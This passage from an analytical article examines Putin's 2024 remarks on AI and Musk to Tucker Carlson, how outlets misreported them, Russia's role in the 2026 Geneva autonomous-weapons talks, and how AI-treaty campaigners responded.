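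Russia had an opportunity to act on it six weeks later. From 16 November, the 128 members of the CCW met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Russia held up the talks on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). On 19 November, Putin said that AI must develop without creating threats to security, the state broadcaster RT reported in *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ* (2026). Russia was still stalling the talks that Friday, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026).

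The meeting ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a promise of further talks to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed this, and the final text leaves open whether the rules will be binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, said that Russian opposition in particular had weakened the outcome. Russia could still argue, as it did in 2023, that existing law is enough to keep a human in charge. But if Putin thinks AI is already making military decisions by itself, it is hard to see why he would think the law needs no updating.

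Five days after the Geneva meeting, Putin spoke at AI Journey, a yearly conference in Russia. He said the country should not impose excessive bans or try to block the technology, because that was "simply impossible", according to Life.ru's *Путин призвал развивать ИИ в интересах России без избыточных запретов* (2026). He was applying his gunpowder argument to Russia's own laws. However, the government does plan some rules. From 1 March 2027, it intends to decide where critical industries must use Russian models, while most companies will stay free to choose.

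He also said that Russia must itself set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. RT's *Путин* (2026) reported this along with his remark that AI could become an even more powerful tool in human hands, including for military use.

A country can set its own standards and still join a treaty that lets others check that it keeps its promises. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union let American inspectors live outside its missile factory at Votkinsk and examine what came out of the gates. Neither RT nor Life.ru reports Putin making a comparable offer for Russian AI.

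## How the remarks were reported and read

In its first three days, the interview drew about 14 million views on YouTube and 185 million on X. The X figure measures views of Carlson's post, including those by people who scrolled past without playing the video. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post counts as a viewer, wherever on the site it appears, and someone who sees it twice can count twice.

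X separately counts how many users played a video to a given point. The AI passage starts about 85% of the way through, so these counts would give some idea of how many people reached it, but Carlson does not appear to have published them. YouTube's total also includes people who left early.

Other figures suggest that most views on X involved little engagement. When the count stood at 150 million, the post had about 860,000 likes, according to *Putin’s interview with US journalist racks 150 mln views on X*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. That is about one like for every 175 views, although many people watch a video without liking it. The Public's Radio's *Tucker Carlson, the fired Fox News star, makes bid for relevance* called X's view statistics unreliable and judged Carlson's new audience far smaller than the three million or more people who had watched him on many nights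 at Fox. The Fox figure is an estimate of people actually watching, though it is much lower than the 185 million views on X.

Many people probably saw only a clip or headline of the AI passage. Citizen Free Press, a right-wing American news aggregator, posted a clip on X the day the interview came out. Its caption quoted Putin saying that there was no stopping Musk, that he was smart and that "you need to reach an agreement with him". The caption ended just before Putin gave his reason, that the process needed rules.

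### Arms control or a compliment

News outlets reported the passage in two quite different ways. The Reuters summary, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ carried as *War and peace*, mentioned the risks of genetics and AI in its first sentence, alongside the war in Ukraine, and gave them their own heading. It included the comparison with nuclear treaties and Putin's long sentence about future negotiations. It mentioned Musk only as the man who had put a chip in a human brain, and left out that Putin had praised him and spoken of the need to come to terms with him.

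The Hill's *Putin praises Elon Musk* quoted nearly everything Putin said about Musk, including the need for rules, but nothing about an international agreement. Its readers would have thought Putin was complimenting Musk, whereas anyone who saw only the Reuters summary would have thought he was talking about arms control. The headline quotes Putin as calling Musk "a smart guy", which is "a smart person" in the Kremlin's English version. The article also repeated the story that Musk had cut off Starlink during a Ukrainian raid, five months after Isaacson corrected it.

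The compliment was the more popular story. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, said that Putin "heaped praise" on Musk, and IBTimes UK used a similar phrase in its headline, *Vladimir Putin Heaps Praise On Elon Musk, Says 'There's No Stopping' Him*. The technology site Fudzilla was ruder, with *Putin fawns over Musk in cosy chat with US hack* (2024). Editors probably chose this angle because Musk was famous and owned the platform on which most people came across the interview. But Putin brought him up straight after saying that mankind faced many threats, and he called Musk smart while explaining why somebody had to persuade him to accept rules. IBTimes UK did report that Putin wanted rules for brain chips, which is probably what he meant.

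SlashGear, another technology site, put regulation first. *Vladimir Putin Commends Elon Musk's Ambition* included the nuclear comparison and correctly reported the agreement as something Putin expected in the future. It also noted that Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and in 2023 had joined a call to pause giant AI experiments. This context was useful because Putin had made Musk sound like someone others would have to persuade to accept limits.

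Foreign policy analysts mostly ignored the passage. The Kennan Institute, a Washington centre for research on Russia and its neighbours, divided the interview into three blocks: Putin's version of history, the treachery of the West and the war. Chatham House's *Putin’s Carlson interview shows the links between Trump talk and Russian messaging* (2024) did not discuss AI either. That was reasonable, because the US Senate was then considering aid to Ukraine and Putin had announced nothing about AI.

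### The errors

NDTV's last quotation from the passage makes no sense. It has Putin saying "It is impossible to use the AI today", as it once was with gunpowder. The Kremlin's English text, as American Rhetoric reproduces it, has "impossible to stop research in genetics or AI". NDTV's version omits "stop" and so loses Putin's point. Readers could not have worked it out, because the article's account of the passage ended there.

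The Kremlin's translators wrote, in odd English, that "genetic researches" had made a superhuman possible. In a smaller but more widespread error, several outlets, including NDTV, IBTimes UK and the NZ Herald, printed "genetic researchers" instead. The NZ Herald also ran two sentences together, so its version wrongly had Putin saying that mankind faces many threats "due to the genetic researchers".

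The NZ Herald also turned Putin's forecast into a demand, reporting him as saying that an international agreement "was needed". The Week's *When Tucker met Vladimir* said he "stressed the need" for one. Both probably rely on the same *Daily Telegraph* article. The Week was summarising a *Telegraph* piece by Rozina Sabur, and its paraphrase closely matches the NZ Herald's text, including the phrase about one man "making leaps and bounds" towards a superhuman. This error matters more than the others because it presents Putin as a supporter of regulating AI now.

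According to the NZ Herald, Putin also admitted that he was no expert and suggested that Musk might have some thoughts on the AI empire. *Claims and warnings*, on the entertainment news site MEAWW, repeated this. Putin made no such suggestion about Musk, whom he mentioned only because of the brain chip.

SlashGear also made Putin sound keener on regulating AI, in its case by adding "[AI and Neuralink]" to his remark that "this process" needed rules. But by the site's own account, Putin was answering a question about brain implants.

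Putin brought up Neuralink, and Carlson only asked what he thought of it, but NDTV and IBTimes UK both wrote that Carlson had raised the subject. The difference matters in judging whether Putin was courting Musk, because someone who volunteers a compliment may have planned it.

### What Musk posted

IBTimes UK reported that Musk did not react to Putin's praise but did praise Carlson, writing that he was "amazing" and that the world needed more journalism like this. The article shows that post, which comes from an account named "Elon Musk (Parody)". It also shows a post from Musk's real account, dated 8 February, which reads in full "Watching it now", above a link.

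That is Musk's only known comment on the interview. It shows that he was interested, or wanted his followers to be, but he posted it before he could have judged the whole interview. He had also helped spread a rumour that the European Union might impose sanctions on Carlson over the trip, which an EU spokesman denied. Chatham House thought Musk gained from the interview because streaming it in full demonstrated his influence over politics in the United States and beyond.

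### Was Putin courting Musk?

At GZERO Media, Kliment (2024) found the praise for Musk more interesting than what Putin said about Donald Trump, who was then running for president. Putin barely mentioned Trump, and Kliment thought this was sensible because only 10% of Americans viewed Putin positively, so his endorsement could have hurt Trump in a general election. Musk was not a candidate, so Putin risked nothing by flattering him. Musk also owned two things that mattered to Russia: the satellite network that Ukrainian troops relied on and the platform showing the interview.

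This is plausible and fits Putin's compliments to Musk before and after the interview. But Kliment relies on a shortened quotation, which goes from "no stopping" Musk to the need to find common ground with him and omits the word "nevertheless" between them. That word makes the second remark a reservation about the first. Someone who only wanted to please Musk would be unlikely to have added that Musk needed to be brought under rules.

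Stanovaya (2024) gives a broader political reading in *Why Putin’s Interview With Tucker Carlson Didn’t Go to Plan*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. She argues that Putin had given up on the American mainstream by the end of 2019 and was speaking to conservatives such as Carlson, Trump and Musk, whom he saw as potential allies who might accept a deal dividing the world into spheres of interest. OSW, a Polish research institute, likewise took the interview as a message to Trump's supporters in *Putin’s interview with Carlson* (2024), and added that Russian propaganda presented Carlson to Russians as a kind of envoy from Trump. Putin's own comments partly support this. On 14 February he said he was grateful to Carlson for acting as an intermediary with the West, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Thanks Right-Wing U.S. Journalist for Interview* (2024).

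Stanovaya was writing about the whole interview, however, and never mentions the AI passage. Her theory explains why Putin might have wanted Musk to think well of him, but not why he answered a question about AI by talking about engineered athletes. Her account of what went wrong helps more with that, because she found Putin inflexible and preoccupied with the subjects he cared about, so that the two men talked past each other.

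The simplest reading is that Putin did not expect the question and repeated things he had said before: the engineered soldier from his 2017 speech and his praise for Musk the previous September. Neuralink's first human implant had been in the news the week before and fit the subject of superhumans. This reading explains the order of the answer and why so little of it concerns AI. Kliment could still be right about the tone, because an improvising politician can also take care not to offend a powerful man. The passage alone does not show how much of the warmth was deliberate.

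### Carlson's own views on AI

In April 2023, ten months before the Putin interview, Musk told Carlson in a Fox News interview that AI could destroy civilisation and that the government should regulate it. When Putin said that somebody needed to persuade Musk to accept rules, Carlson could have replied that Musk had already asked for them, at least for AI, and asked whether Russia would accept them too, but he moved on to Gershkovich.

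Carlson does not seem to have returned to Putin's answer about AI afterwards. In late February 2024 he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast for more than three hours, and the episode's published outline has chapters on Putin, Moscow and nuclear war but none on AI. He later described a private conversation with Putin after the recording. Online.UA's *Tucker Carlson reveals details of private conversation with Putin after interview recording* reports him as saying that Putin worried the war could become a nuclear conflict and complained that he had not spoken to President Biden since the invasion.

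Carlson's own views on AI were far more drastic than Putin's. On Joe Rogan's podcast in April 2024, he said that if AI threatened humanity, people had a moral duty to destroy it immediately, and he asked why nobody blew up the data centres. Putin had told him ten weeks earlier that stopping the research was impossible, but Carlson evidently disagreed or had not thought much about the answer.

### AI safety writers and treaty campaigners

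No AI safety researcher or treaty campaigner appears to have published an article or statement responding to Putin's remarks, though some may well have posted about them on X.

This is surprising at first sight, because campaigners wanted an international agreement on AI, and the president of a nuclear power had predicted one and compared AI with nuclear weapons. PauseAI, a group that wants a global halt to the training of the most powerful models, argues that no country will stop for long while its competitors continue, so governments need to negotiate a treaty at a summit. Campaigners could have cited Putin's forecast as evidence that even a hostile government might take part.

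There were good reasons not to take up the remark, though. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons was no longer news, because in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Putin had offered no policy to support or oppose. Russia did not build any of the leading models, and two years into the invasion of Ukraine, his backing would probably have hurt a campaign in the West. Readers who relied on The Hill or NDTV would not have known that he had mentioned an international agreement.

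The campaigners made more use of Carlson than of Putin. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, written after Trump won the 2024 election, lists people around him who recognised the danger from AI, including his daughter Ivanka, Musk and "even the right-wing Tucker Carlson". It quotes Carlson asking why people are "sitting back and allowing this to happen" if they believe AI could wipe out or enslave humanity. Under the proposed treaty, governments would promise in advance to halt dangerous training once their experts judged that humans were close to losing control of AI. Putin had expected governments to start negotiating only after humanity felt the threat, which would leave much less time to agree on what to do.
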